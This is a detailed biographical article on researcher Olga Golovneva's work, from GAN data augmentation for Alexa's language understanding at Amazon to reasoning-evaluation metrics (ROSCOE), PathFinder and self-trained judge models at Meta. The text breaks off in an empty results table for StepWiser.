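# The career of Olga Golovneva, AI researcher at Amazon and Meta

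## From Amazon's Alexa to Meta's research lab

Olga Golovneva is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on language technology at Amazon and Meta. At Amazon she worked on the software that voice assistants such as Alexa use to interpret spoken requests. At Meta she joined the research lab FAIR and turned to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Her papers there cover how to measure the quality of a model's reasoning, train models to judge other models, and change how models read and learn text. Little about her is public beyond her papers, so most of the dates in her career come from the affiliations listed on them.

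### A career dated by its papers

dblp's *Olga Golovneva*, her entry in a computer-science bibliography, starts with two papers from December 2020. Golovneva and Peris (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Annotated Data Augmentation in Data Sparse NLU*, give her workplace as Amazon in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Tan and Golovneva (2020), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning Approaches in Multilingual Conversational Agent Models*, give Amazon without a city. In machine learning the first author, the person named first on a paper, has usually led the work. By that convention the paper with Charith Peris is hers, and the one with Lizhen Tan is a project she joined.

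The bibliography lists nothing from 2021. Her third Amazon paper, *Cross-lingual transfer for low-resource Arabic language understanding*, written with Abboud and DiPersio, came out in December 2022, after she had left the company. It lists her under both Alexa AI and "FAIR Labs, Meta, Washington, DC", and notes in a footnote that she did the work while at Amazon. The same month, she and six co-authors released ROSCOE, a set of metrics for reasoning chains, the written steps a model produces on the way to its answer.

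She therefore changed employers between December 2020 and December 2022. The Arabic paper cites research from July 2021, which would be consistent with her leaving after that summer, but her co-authors could have added those references after she left.

FAIR stands for Fundamental AI Research, according to the speakers' agency page *Joelle Pineau keynote speaker*. Meta's ten AI research labs had 500 employees, according to *Joelle Pineau*, Carnegie Mellon University's 2023 profile of the computer scientist who then directed them. Golovneva was still at FAIR in May 2024, when *Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave her affiliation as "FAIR at Meta".

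The latest dated evidence of her employer is an April 2025 program entry from the International Conference on Learning Representations, *Keynote #3*, which lists her as a speaker from "Meta AI" and misspells her surname in the heading. dblp lists papers by her from as late as September 2025, but it does not record affiliations.

She gave that keynote at the ICLR workshop *Modular, Collaborative and Decentralized Deep Learning*, listed for April 26, 2025, Pacific time. The organizers wanted an alternative to training one huge model from scratch, in which several teams would build parts independently and then combine them. The workshop's published scope includes systems made of separately trained "experts", which are also the subject of Branch-Train-MiX, a 2024 paper she co-wrote. The program entry has no abstract describing her talk.

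There appears to be no reliable public account of her education or any job before Amazon. Her profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lists eight papers but has no biography. There also seems to be no interview, post or recorded talk in which she explains her views on AI or its risks.

### Generating training data for a voice assistant

A voice assistant uses one program to turn speech into words and another to work out what the speaker wants. Engineers call the second job natural language understanding, or NLU, and it involves three tasks. The software has to pick a domain, such as music or alarms, and an intent within that domain, such as playing a song. It also has to find the words that name particular things, known as slots. For "play Bohemian Rhapsody by Queen", the correct output is the music domain, the intent of playing a song, "Bohemian Rhapsody" as the song name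 and "Queen" as the artist name.

An NLU model must be trained on many annotated requests, which are requests paired with these labels. People have to write the labels, so a new language or feature can require weeks of manual work before the assistant handles it well. Golovneva and Peris set out to reduce that work. They started from a small set of common requests, known at Amazon as Golden utterances, and trained a neural network to produce more in the same style.

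To avoid having people annotate the new requests, the pair put the labels in the training text. Each example began with its domain and intent, and every word after that had its own label, so "queen" became "queen:artist_name" and a word such as "by" was labeled "none". A network that learned to write in this format would generate each request with its annotation.

Golovneva and Peris used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. For images, the discriminator's output can guide the generator directly, because a pixel can be made slightly lighter or darker. Words can't be adjusted gradually in this way, so the generator can only replace one word with another. SeqGAN, a 2017 method that they adapted, handles this by using the discriminator's score as a reward, a number used in training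 to rate a model's output. The generator then shifts toward the choices that receive higher rewards.

The pair first trained the generator to imitate the Golden requests, and then trained the discriminator to distinguish real requests from generated ones, with 80 passes for each. After that, they alternated between the two networks for 600 rounds. In each round, they updated the generator once and then trained the discriminator for 35 steps on equal numbers of real and newly generated requests.

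The paper's main comparison concerns what exactly the discriminator should score. With a sentence-level reward, it scores only complete sentences, which gives the generator little help in deciding on the third word of eight. The remedy is the rollout, a completion sampled from an unfinished text. The method keeps the words written so far, lets the generator finish the sentence N times, and averages the discriminator's scores for the results:

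reward for a word = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N) / N

Here D₁ is the score of the first completed sentence, D₂ that of the second, and so on. A high average means the unfinished sentence was promising.

With a token-level reward, the discriminator scores each word (in this paper a token is a word plus its label) in light of the words before it:

reward for a word = −log D(word | earlier words)

D is now the probability the discriminator assigns to the word, so a less expected word gets a higher reward. The pair took this formula from earlier research, some of which aimed to make generated text more varied, and added rollouts. They had the generator complete each partial sentence several times and averaged the token-level rewards over all the completions, instead of relying on the scores from a single sentence.

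To test this, they used English to simulate a new language. They started with a public set of 43,000 English requests about weather, alarms and reminders. Within each intent, they took the most frequent 20% of requests and removed the duplicates, which left 943 stand-ins for Golden utterances: 513 for reminders, 228 for weather and 202 for alarms. They trained the GAN on these, added its output to the 943, trained an NLU model on the mixture and evaluated it on a separate test set.

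A larger training set can help just by being larger, even if it only repeats the same few sentences. To check for this, Golovneva and Peris also trained models on Golden requests repeated until the count matched, a method called upsampling. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. Slot F1 combines the share of the model's slot labels that were right with the share of true slots it found, and frame accuracy is the share of requests for which the model got everything right. Each upsampling row is the control for the row above it.

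| Training data | Domain accuracy | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 | Frame accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden requests only | 96.83 | 84.00 | 86.19 | 46.44 |
| With synthetic data, token-level reward (all sentences) | 97.11 | 87.70 | 86.53 | 47.95 |
| Upsampling to the same size | 97.50 | 89.64 | 86.26 | 48.47 |
| With synthetic data, token-level reward and rollouts (unique sentences) | 97.22 | 90.06 | 86.77 | 48.44 |
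| Upsampling to the same size | 97.81 | 88.64 | 86.12 | 47.70 |

With the plain token-level reward, the synthetic data raised intent accuracy by almost four points, but upsampling, which repeats the original requests, raised it by more than five. With rollouts, the synthetic data beat upsampling on everything except domain accuracy. Compared with the Golden-only model, intent accuracy rose by 7.21% and frame accuracy by 4.30%. These are relative changes, as are most of the gains the pair report.

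This advantage was fairly narrow because it depended on which generated requests they kept. The generator produced 9,600 requests per domain, and the good result came from discarding duplicates. When the pair kept all the requests, upsampling did better on all four measures. When they added only as many synthetic requests as there were Golden ones, intent accuracy dropped to 81.86%, below its starting level. The highest intent accuracy, 90.56%, came from a sentence-level reward without averaging over rollouts, but that setup's frame accuracy was 4.43% below the Golden-only model's.

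In the paper's main text, the rollout version is ahead of upsampling on domain accuracy and slightly behind on frame accuracy, but the like-for-like figures in the appendix show the reverse. This small mismatch seems to arise because the main text compares the unique synthetic sentences with the larger upsampled set.

The gains also varied by domain. Intent accuracy rose by more than 14% for both alarms and reminders with rollouts. For weather it barely changed, and it fell when the plain token-level reward was used. Weather had little room to improve, since the Golden requests alone already gave 97.5%. The generated weather requests were also less varied and closer to existing ones, so the pair suspected that the generator was mostly reproducing its input.

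Their second experiment simulated adding a new feature in a language the assistant already supports. They cut one domain down to its Golden requests and left the other two at full size. They also started the GAN with word embeddings (numerical representations of words) trained on the two large domains. With rollouts, intent accuracy in the reduced domain rose from 74.75% to 85.32% for alarms and from 80.81% to 93.24% for reminders. When weather was the reduced domain, its intent accuracy rose by half a percent, but overall frame accuracy fell by 3.46%. The relative gains for alarms and reminders are about the same as in the first experiment, but the pair report no upsampling control for these gains, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the GAN.

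Golovneva and Peris also read through the errors and found that the method can amplify mistakes in the seed data. Some frequent reminders appeared among the Golden requests both with and without a date label on "tomorrow". Removing duplicates left one copy of each version, which gave the rare mistake as much weight as the correct label. The NLU model then failed to recognize "tomorrow" in sentences of that form.

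### Borrowing from other languages

The other two Amazon papers address a shortage of labels by reusing what a model has learned from languages that have plenty, rather than by generating new requests.

Tan and Golovneva asked whether one model could replace the separate models companies usually build for each country. Their data consisted of annotated requests in UK English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi, covering seven domains. The three European languages had between 2.1 and 2.9 million training requests each, and Hindi had about 370,000. Their neural network had an encoder, which turns a request into an internal representation, and decoders, which turn that representation into an intent and slot labels. They trained a network on one or two of the languages with more data, usually English, then moved parts of it into a new multilingual model for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller,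 chosen set of examples).

Moving the encoder worked best. Across English, Spanish and Italian, frame accuracy improved by about 1% over older single-language models. Most of that gain came from the new network, since the multilingual model gained 0.71% without any transfer. Hindi improved by more than 1%, although it is the least similar of the four languages. Tan and Golovneva thought its smaller dataset had left more to learn. Moving the decoders as well made results slightly worse for the languages other than English. A decoder can output only labels it was trained on, and English lacked some of the labels used for the other languages. For a company, having a single model to maintain, at about the same running speed, was probably more attractive than the 1% improvement.

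The Arabic study was a harder test because Arabic is further from the source languages and the task was much bigger. Abboud and colleagues evaluated their models on 864,127 real Arabic requests to a commercial assistant, spanning 18 domains, 333 intents and 268 slot labels. Arabic often uses one word where English uses several. For instance, the "two" in "two boxes" is an ending on the Arabic word for "box", so a slot may be only part of a word. The team split off such endings when they affected the meaning.

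They built on BERT, an earlier kind of language model that learns by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. They trained one version on Arabic text alone, another on Arabic and English, and a third on Arabic, English and French. The text came from Wikipedia and from requests to the assistant, including about 36 million English requests that the team had machine-translated into Arabic. They then compressed each model to make it fast enough for a product, and fine-tuned it on annotated requests.

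The other languages helped most when Arabic labels were scarce. With about ten annotated Arabic requests per intent, the trilingual model made 20.76% fewer errors on intents and slots than the Arabic-only model, and 30.21% fewer on domains. Adding only English reduced these errors by 15.06% and 27.33%. Adding machine-translated annotated requests brought the reduction in intent and slot errors to 23.21%. The team did not publish the Arabic-only model's error rates, so these relative figures do not show how well the assistant would have served an Arabic speaker.

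Real Arabic labels made a much bigger difference. When the team fine-tuned on 369,485 annotated Arabic requests, intent and slot errors fell by 49.32% even for the Arabic-only model, by 52.49% for the trilingual model, and by 55.24% for the one with only English. The foreign data raised errors in a few areas. On calls and messages, the trilingual model's errors were 9.93% higher than the Arabic-only model's, and the team traced problems there to phrases such as "hang up", which is two words in English and one in Arabic.

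Abboud and colleagues also compared their models with a public model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. When neither model had been trained on annotated Arabic, their trilingual model did far better, which they attributed to its training on real requests to an assistant. When both were trained on all the annotated Arabic and the translated data, the public model, which was somewhat larger, did slightly better.

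## Measuring the quality of step-by-step reasoning

In 2022, researchers were finding that language models solved more problems if they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Most studies graded only the final answer, which can be right even when the steps leading to it are wrong. In one test, Golovneva's new team at Meta gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, a passage about 6,000 Polish troops who defeated 20,000 Turks and Tatars. When the team asked whether the two forces differed by 14,000, GPT-3 got the subtraction wrong, writing "6000-20000=14000", but still answered correctly that they did.

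Golovneva's first papers at Meta addressed this problem. Her main collaborators were Maryam Fazel-Zarandi, Luke Zettlemoyer and Asli Celikyilmaz, a Meta researcher who had co-written a 2020 survey on evaluating machine-written text. dblp lists Golovneva and Celikyilmaz as co-authors of seven works, whose first versions date from 2022 to 2024.

Two of the seven, ROSCOE and ALERT, came out in December 2022. Golovneva led ROSCOE and worked on ALERT, a set of 20 datasets that test ten reasoning skills. *ALERT* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on worked explanations raised its main score by 15.22%, while fine-tuning on answers alone sometimes made a model worse. Fine-tuning also made models depend on the format of their training prompts, though less so when the training included explanations.

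### Error types and metrics in ROSCOE

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, began by reading chains that language models had written and sorting the mistakes. They arrived at nine types:

- faulty grammar
- facts that do not match the problem
- hallucination, meaning irrelevant or wrong information that the problem never gave
- redundancy, meaning information that may be true but does not help answer the question
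- repetition of an earlier step
- missing steps
- incoherence, such as steps that contradict each other
- failures of common sense
- arithmetic errors

They then designed 18 metrics to detect such mistakes. Each metric runs from 0 (failure) to 1 (perfect) and belongs to one of four families. Semantic alignment compares individual steps or words with the problem statement, and semantic similarity mostly compares whole texts. Logical inference uses a separate model to estimate the probability that a step contradicts the problem or another step. Language coherence covers grammar and how well GPT-2, an older language model, can predict the text.

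Some metrics also need a reference solution, a correct chain written in advance. Reference solutions are often unavailable, so the team focused on metrics that need only the problem and the model's chain.

Faithfulness-Step, from the semantic alignment family, shows how the comparisons work. A neural network converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. For each step, the metric takes the most similar sentence in the problem and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

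alignment of a step = (1 + highest cosine similarity to any source sentence) / 2

Faithfulness-Step is the average over all N steps:

Faithfulness-Step = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

Here a₁ is the alignment of the first step, a₂ is the alignment of the second, and so on. Suppose the problem is "A shop has 12 lamps. It sells 5 of them. How many lamps remain?" and a model writes two steps. The similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

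| Step | Similarity to "A shop has 12 lamps" | Similarity to "It sells 5 of them" | Similarity to "How many lamps remain?" | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The shop starts with 12 lamps." | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | (1 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.95 |
| "It sells 5, so 12 − 5 = 8 remain." | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | (1 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.85 |

The chain scores (0.95 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.90, even though it gives 12 − 5 as 8 instead of 7. The metric doesn't check the subtraction, and changing the 8 to a 7 might barely change the embedding.

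The team fine-tuned an existing sentence-similarity model to make the embeddings more sensitive to such differences. They trained it to place a problem close to its correct chain and far from a corrupted version of it. They also ran the metrics with two off-the-shelf embedding models for comparison.

### Corrupted chains and human judges

The first test used chains with known errors. The team took human-written solutions from six datasets covering math, logic, science and common sense, and corrupted half of them. The 12 types of error included repeating, deleting or reordering steps, negating a statement and inserting a step from an unrelated problem. In math problems, the team also changed or shuffled the numbers and operations.

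The second test used real mistakes by language models. The team collected 965 chains on five datasets. GPT-3 wrote most of them, and those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, came from earlier research. Five expert annotators rated each chain from 1 to 5 for overall quality and coherence and marked the types of error it contained, which took about two and a half minutes per chain. The team had first tried anonymous crowd workers but struggled to get accurate labels, even at average rates above $30 an hour.

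The team compared metrics using a statistic called Somers' D, which is the probability that a randomly chosen sound chain scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one, minus the probability that it scores lower. A value of 1 means the metric separates the two groups perfectly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to score flawed chains higher.

The table compares ROSCOE with earlier metrics for machine-written text, all used without reference solutions. Each figure is a metric's best result on any single type of error.

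| Dataset | Source of errors | Best earlier metric | Best ROSCOE metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science) | Deliberate corruption | 0.453 | 0.955 |
| MATH (competition math) | Deliberate corruption | 0.282 | 0.949 |
| AQuA (algebra) | Deliberate corruption | 0.317 | 0.991 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | Deliberate corruption | 0.513 | 0.788 |
| EQASC (common sense) | Deliberate corruption | 0.485 | 1.000 |
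| ASDiv (arithmetic) | Deliberate corruption | 0.396 | 0.879 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | Language model | 0.462 | 0.824 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | Language model | 0.256 | 0.638 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | Language model | 0.647 | 0.799 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | Language model | 0.275 | 0.658 |
| SemEval (common sense) | Language model | None above zero | 0.535 |

ROSCOE scored highest on all 11 datasets, but its scores were lower on real mistakes than on most of the artificial ones. Fine-tuning the embeddings on corrupted chains helped greatly on ASDiv, but an off-the-shelf embedding model gave the best result on four of the five human-judged datasets.

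### Similarity and validity

A step can resemble the problem closely and still be wrong, and the detailed results suggest that this seriously limited ROSCOE. On all five datasets of human-judged chains, its top score came from a metric designed to detect repetition. These metrics were detecting redundancy on four datasets and hallucination on e-SNLI, where annotators had found hallucination in only four chains.

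BARTScore, an earlier metric, had a D of −0.835 for redundancy on DROP, meaning that it consistently gave the padded chains higher scores. With its scores reversed, it would have detected redundancy about as well as ROSCOE, which had a D of 0.824.

Errors of substance were harder to detect. On GSM8K, the annotators found missing steps in 81 of 200 chains, faulty logic in 57, factual errors in 56 and redundancy in only 13. ROSCOE's best D was 0.354 for missing steps, 0.219 for logic and 0.345 for factual errors. It still outperformed the earlier metrics, but these values are too low to rely on its scores to catch a particular bad step.

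Golovneva and colleagues reported an especially clear failure of Faithfulness-Step. Its D for factual errors on GSM8K was 0.014, and its scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 whether or not a chain had such an error. One problem was to find the cost of two sandwiches, two bags of chips and two cookies, plus a delivery fee and a tip. The model counted only one of each item and got $17 instead of $29. A version of the metric that also compares individual words gave this chain 0.801, among the highest scores. On another dataset, a correct explanation that a present was for Father's Day rather than Christmas scored only 0.635 because its wording was not close enough to the story's.

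The contradiction checks were meant to cover some of this, but they were weak on math. The logical inference family reached only 0.331 on the corrupted MATH chains and 0.424 on the corrupted AQuA chains.

A reference solution helped a lot. On GSM8K, it raised the best D for overall quality from 0.322 to 0.806. But using one requires someone to have solved the problem already. Users would also have to recalibrate the metrics for each new dataset. A cutoff that identified repetition in EntailmentBank would have flagged nearly every EQASC chain, including the sound ones.

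ROSCOE was therefore better at finding padded or off-topic reasoning than at establishing that one step followed from another.

### PathFinder: checking steps during generation

*ROSCOE* left open whether its metrics could help models answer better. A year later, *PathFinder* (Golovneva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) applied similar checks while a model was generating text.

A language model normally writes one chain from start to finish, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. PathFinder instead has the model propose several versions of the next step, then several continuations of each, which produces a tree of possible chains. To keep the tree manageable, it favors branches whose latest step the model considers likely, using this score:

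step score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N^λ

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens (words or pieces of words) in the step, and λ adjusts for length. Some randomness in the selection keeps the branches varied.

Two checks in PathFinder resemble ROSCOE's. The language model has to rewrite a new step if its cosine similarity to an earlier step is above 0.9, or if a separate model classifies it as contradicting the problem or previous steps. After two failed attempts, PathFinder drops the branch.

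It then selects one of the finished chains. The simplest method picks the chain that shares the most three-word sequences with the others, on the assumption that correct chains tend to be similar. The team also tried using a second language model, called a verifier, to assess each chain.

They tested PathFinder on LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. One baseline was self-consistency, an existing method that samples complete reasoning chains (16 here) and takes the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

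| Method | GSM8K (math) | StrategyQA (common sense) | CSQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, one chain | 11.0 | 61.1 | 43.3 |
| LLaMA-7B with self-consistency | 15.3 | 64.8 | 46.9 |
| PathFinder, shared word sequences | 11.3 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| PathFinder, GPT-3.5 verifier | 15.4 | 61.7 | 56.3 |

The paper's reported average improvement of 6% matches only the results of the version that used a verifier from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, a stronger model than the one doing the reasoning. The version that used shared word sequences instead gained less than two percentage points on average and did worse on StrategyQA. Self-consistency roughly tied with the GPT-3.5 version on GSM8K and beat it on StrategyQA, so PathFinder had a clear advantage only on CSQA.

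Growing a tree also took more computation than sampling complete chains. In the team's CSQA experiments, with shared word sequences as the selection method, trees beat complete chains only when the model proposed at least eight versions of each step. On GSM8K, a tree that wide took an average of 5.3 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 0.8 for complete chains. The selection methods also missed some correct answers that the trees contained, so Golovneva and colleagues concluded that better selection could raise accuracy significantly. They expected better pruning and selection to reduce computation too, because fewer sampled paths would be needed to produce gains.

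### Shepherd: feedback in words

A ROSCOE score can show that something is wrong with a chain of reasoning, but not how to fix it. Shepherd, a critic model released in August 2023, writes feedback on another model's answers. Tianlu Wang and Ping Yu were joint first authors, and Golovneva was one of the eight other authors.

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 8,000 examples, each with a question, an answer and a critique. Most came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums, where replies often correct earlier answers. The team looked for phrases such as "wrong" or "I agree" and for critiques that had led someone to edit an answer. They also used votes as a rough check on accuracy. For example, a critique that called an answer wrong needed more net votes than the answer.

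Another 1,317 examples came from paid experts, who labeled errors in model-written answers by type. The experts also commented on redundancy, the kind of error ROSCOE had detected best, but the team did not find those comments helpful and discarded them.

The team compared Shepherd's feedback with that of three other models on 352 questions and answers. People and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, each judged which feedback was better. Against ChatGPT, Shepherd had a win rate of 56.0% according to GPT-4 and 49.6% according to people, which is effectively a tie. Against SelFee, another critic built on LLaMA-7B with 178,000 examples, its win rate was 53.0% according to GPT-4 and 59.7% according to people. Both sets of judgments strongly favored Shepherd over Alpaca, a general-purpose model of the same size.

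The human result is probably the better guide to how Shepherd compared with ChatGPT. The team had used GPT-4 to choose which version of Shepherd to keep, which may have biased GPT-4's later judgments toward Shepherd. GPT-4 also scored feedback too high when it graded one piece at a time instead of comparing two. It gave Alpaca's feedback an average of 4.7 out of 7, while people gave it 2.9. People found that Shepherd offered very useful suggestions more often than ChatGPT, but also more often misjudged whether the answer was right.

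### How researchers evaluate steps now

The models in these experiments are long out of date, but models still reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark in which up to 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level math problems relied on invalid reasoning.

Lee and Hockenmaier's survey separates four properties that earlier metrics often mixed together. A step is grounded if it matches the information in the question, valid if it contains no error of logic or calculation, coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs, and useful if it helps reach the right answer. They warn that a model good at judging one property may be poor at judging another, and cite Golovneva's work from this period as an example of using one model to judge both groundedness and validity. Faithfulness-Step measures groundedness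 at best, which helps explain why it missed so many errors.

Newer methods usually use language models to judge the steps. A process reward model gives each step a numerical score. It is trained either on steps labeled correct or incorrect, or on estimates of how likely a step is to lead to the right answer. Researchers also prompt general-purpose models to find the first mistake in a chain, or train models to write an assessment before giving a score. Golovneva later worked on such judges, including StepWiser in 2025.

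Researchers can sometimes check the steps directly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends verifying the arithmetic in math problems, running formal proofs through a proof checker and replaying the actions of AI agents that use software tools. It argues that claims about a model's reasoning need evidence that both the intermediate steps and the answer are correct.

ROSCOE takes little compute to run and needs no human labels marking which steps are correct. Its separate scores also give some indication of what kind of error to look for. But none of its 18 metrics recalculates a sum or checks a proof, so a good ROSCOE score is weak evidence that the reasoning is valid.

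## Training models to judge other models

From 2024, Golovneva worked on judges (also called evaluators), which are language models that score answers or pick the better of two. Judges matter because their judgments are used to train other models. In a typical setup, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best and the worst, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the best one. If the judge overlooks errors or favors long answers, the trained model will probably make those errors or write long answers.

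Developers usually train judges on preference pairs labeled by people. These labels are expensive, especially for code and math, where only experts can provide them, and they go out of date as models improve. Golovneva and her colleagues looked for ways to train judges with few or no human labels.

She co-authored these papers, whose first authors were Tianhao Wu (Meta-Rewarding, July 2024), Tianlu Wang (Self-Taught Evaluators, August 2024) and Wei Xiong (StepWiser, August 2025). StepWiser lists Golovneva at FAIR four months after her ICLR keynote.

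Three co-authors appear repeatedly in Golovneva's work from this point on. dblp lists ten works she wrote with Jason Weston, a researcher at FAIR and New York University, more than with anyone else. It lists nine with Wang, a FAIR researcher who was also joint first author of Shepherd, and eight with Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, also at FAIR, who is the last author of both Meta-Rewarding and StepWiser. She also worked with members of this group on papers about selecting training prompts (R.I.P.), generating them (CoT-Self-Instruct) and learning from conversations with users.

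### Self-Taught Evaluators

To train a judge without human labels, researchers need pairs of answers in which they already know which is worse. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues made such pairs by altering the question.

The team took 20,582 requests that people had typed to a chatbot, all of which called for reasoning. A model called Mixtral answered each request normally, then wrote a similar request and answered that one as well as it could. To use an invented example, suppose the original request asks how long a 300-kilometer train trip takes at 100 kilometers an hour, and the altered one changes the speed to 60. "Five hours" is a good answer to the altered request but a wrong answer to the original, so the team could label it the worse of the two answers to the original without asking a person to judge them.

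The training then ran in a loop:

1. The current judge read each original request with its two answers, in random order, and wrote 15 assessments. Each assessment contained a reasoning chain and a verdict.
2. The team threw out the assessments that picked the wrong answer and kept one of the correct ones at random. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the request.
3. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the assessments they had kept.
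4. The resulting model became the judge for the next round.

Mixtral wrote the assessments for the first round. Each later round started again from the original Llama model and used assessments from the latest judge. A better judge gets more pairs right, so the training set can grow to include harder cases.

The team tested the judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The human labels come from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 annotations.

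| Judge | Overall | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Self-taught, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Self-taught, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Trained on human labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Trained on human labels, round 3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
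| Classifier trained on human labels | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

Taking the majority verdict of 32 samples raised the self-taught judge's score to 88.7. Altering the requests to get worse answers also worked better than asking a model to write bad ones, which gave a score of only 80.7 after one round of training.

Training on human labels gave better results after one round, and the self-taught judge did better only after several. Its advantage came mostly from hard chat questions. On reasoning, it still did much worse than the judges trained on human labels, even though all its training requests came from that category. The classifier, which outputs a score without explaining it, was slightly better overall.

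Improvements on other tests were smaller. On MT-Bench, which compares verdicts with people's preferences, agreement rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The method also depends indirectly on human judgment because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged, the starting model must already be reasonably well aligned with human preferences.

### Meta-Rewarding: one model in three roles

Self-Taught Evaluators produces a separate judge, whereas in the earlier Self-Rewarding method, a single model answers prompts, scores its own answers and trains on the resulting preference pairs. Its answers improve, but the process doesn't directly train it to judge, so progress can stall. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added judge training by giving the model another role.

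As the actor, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt. As the judge, it scored every answer 11 times on a five-point scale, and the team averaged the scores. As the meta-judge, it compared pairs of its own assessments of one answer and decided which was more accurate. For these comparisons, the team chose the answer whose scores had varied most.

This gave them two kinds of preference pairs, answers and assessments. They trained the model on both kinds for two rounds and on answers alone for two more, using 5,000 prompts per round. Another model generated the prompts, but the team had used some human data before the first round, fine-tuning Llama on human-ranked answers to teach it to judge.

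Judges tend to favor long answers, so a model trained on its own scores can become steadily wordier. To counter this, the team treated answers with similar scores as equally good. An answer counted as one of the best if its score was at least:

cutoff = (1 − ρ) × highest score + ρ × lowest score

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how wide the top-scoring group is. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, the cutoff is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. The team took the shortest answer above the cutoff as the preferred one and the longest answer from the lowest-scoring group as the rejected one. Answers averaged 1,899 characters at the start and 2,003 after the fourth round. Without this length control, they would have averaged 2,212 after the fourth round.

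The team measured the results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. The Self-Rewarding runs used the same length control.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
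|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After initial fine-tuning | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 also occurred without the meta-judge, which added about four points by the end. On Arena-Hard, the final difference of 1.8 points is within the margin of error.

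The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. On pairs of answers selected by GPT-4, its agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 56.0% to 57.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

### StepWiser: judging one step at a time

The judges in both 2024 papers assess whole answers. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) returned to the problem of finding the bad step in a reasoning chain, which Golovneva had worked on in ROSCOE.

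The team first had to define a step, because splitting a chain of reasoning at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. They wrote rules for dividing a chain into chunks that each serve one purpose, and used a larger model to split correct solutions this way. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, to mark the chunks as they generated solutions. This cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8, with no loss of accuracy on math problems.

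To label the chunks without human help, the team used rollouts, as Golovneva and Peris had in 2020 to score unfinished sentences. From the end of each chunk, the model completed the solution 16 times, and a program checked the final answers:

success rate after a chunk = correct completions / 16

The simplest rule labels a chunk good if any completion succeeds, but this ignores whether the chunk helped or hurt. If 12 of 16 completions succeed before a chunk and 6 of 16 after it, this rule still labels the chunk good. Another rule divides the new success rate by the old one and labels the chunk good only if the result exceeds a threshold, which is 0.7 for the larger model. In this example the result is 0.5, so that rule labels the chunk bad. A third rule combines the current success rate with a measure of how much the chunk changed the chance of success.

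The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn a reward. It read the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, wrote an analysis, and gave a verdict of positive or negative. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.

ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first mistake in a solution, as marked by human annotators. Its score combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. These results use the ratio rule.

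| Judge | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
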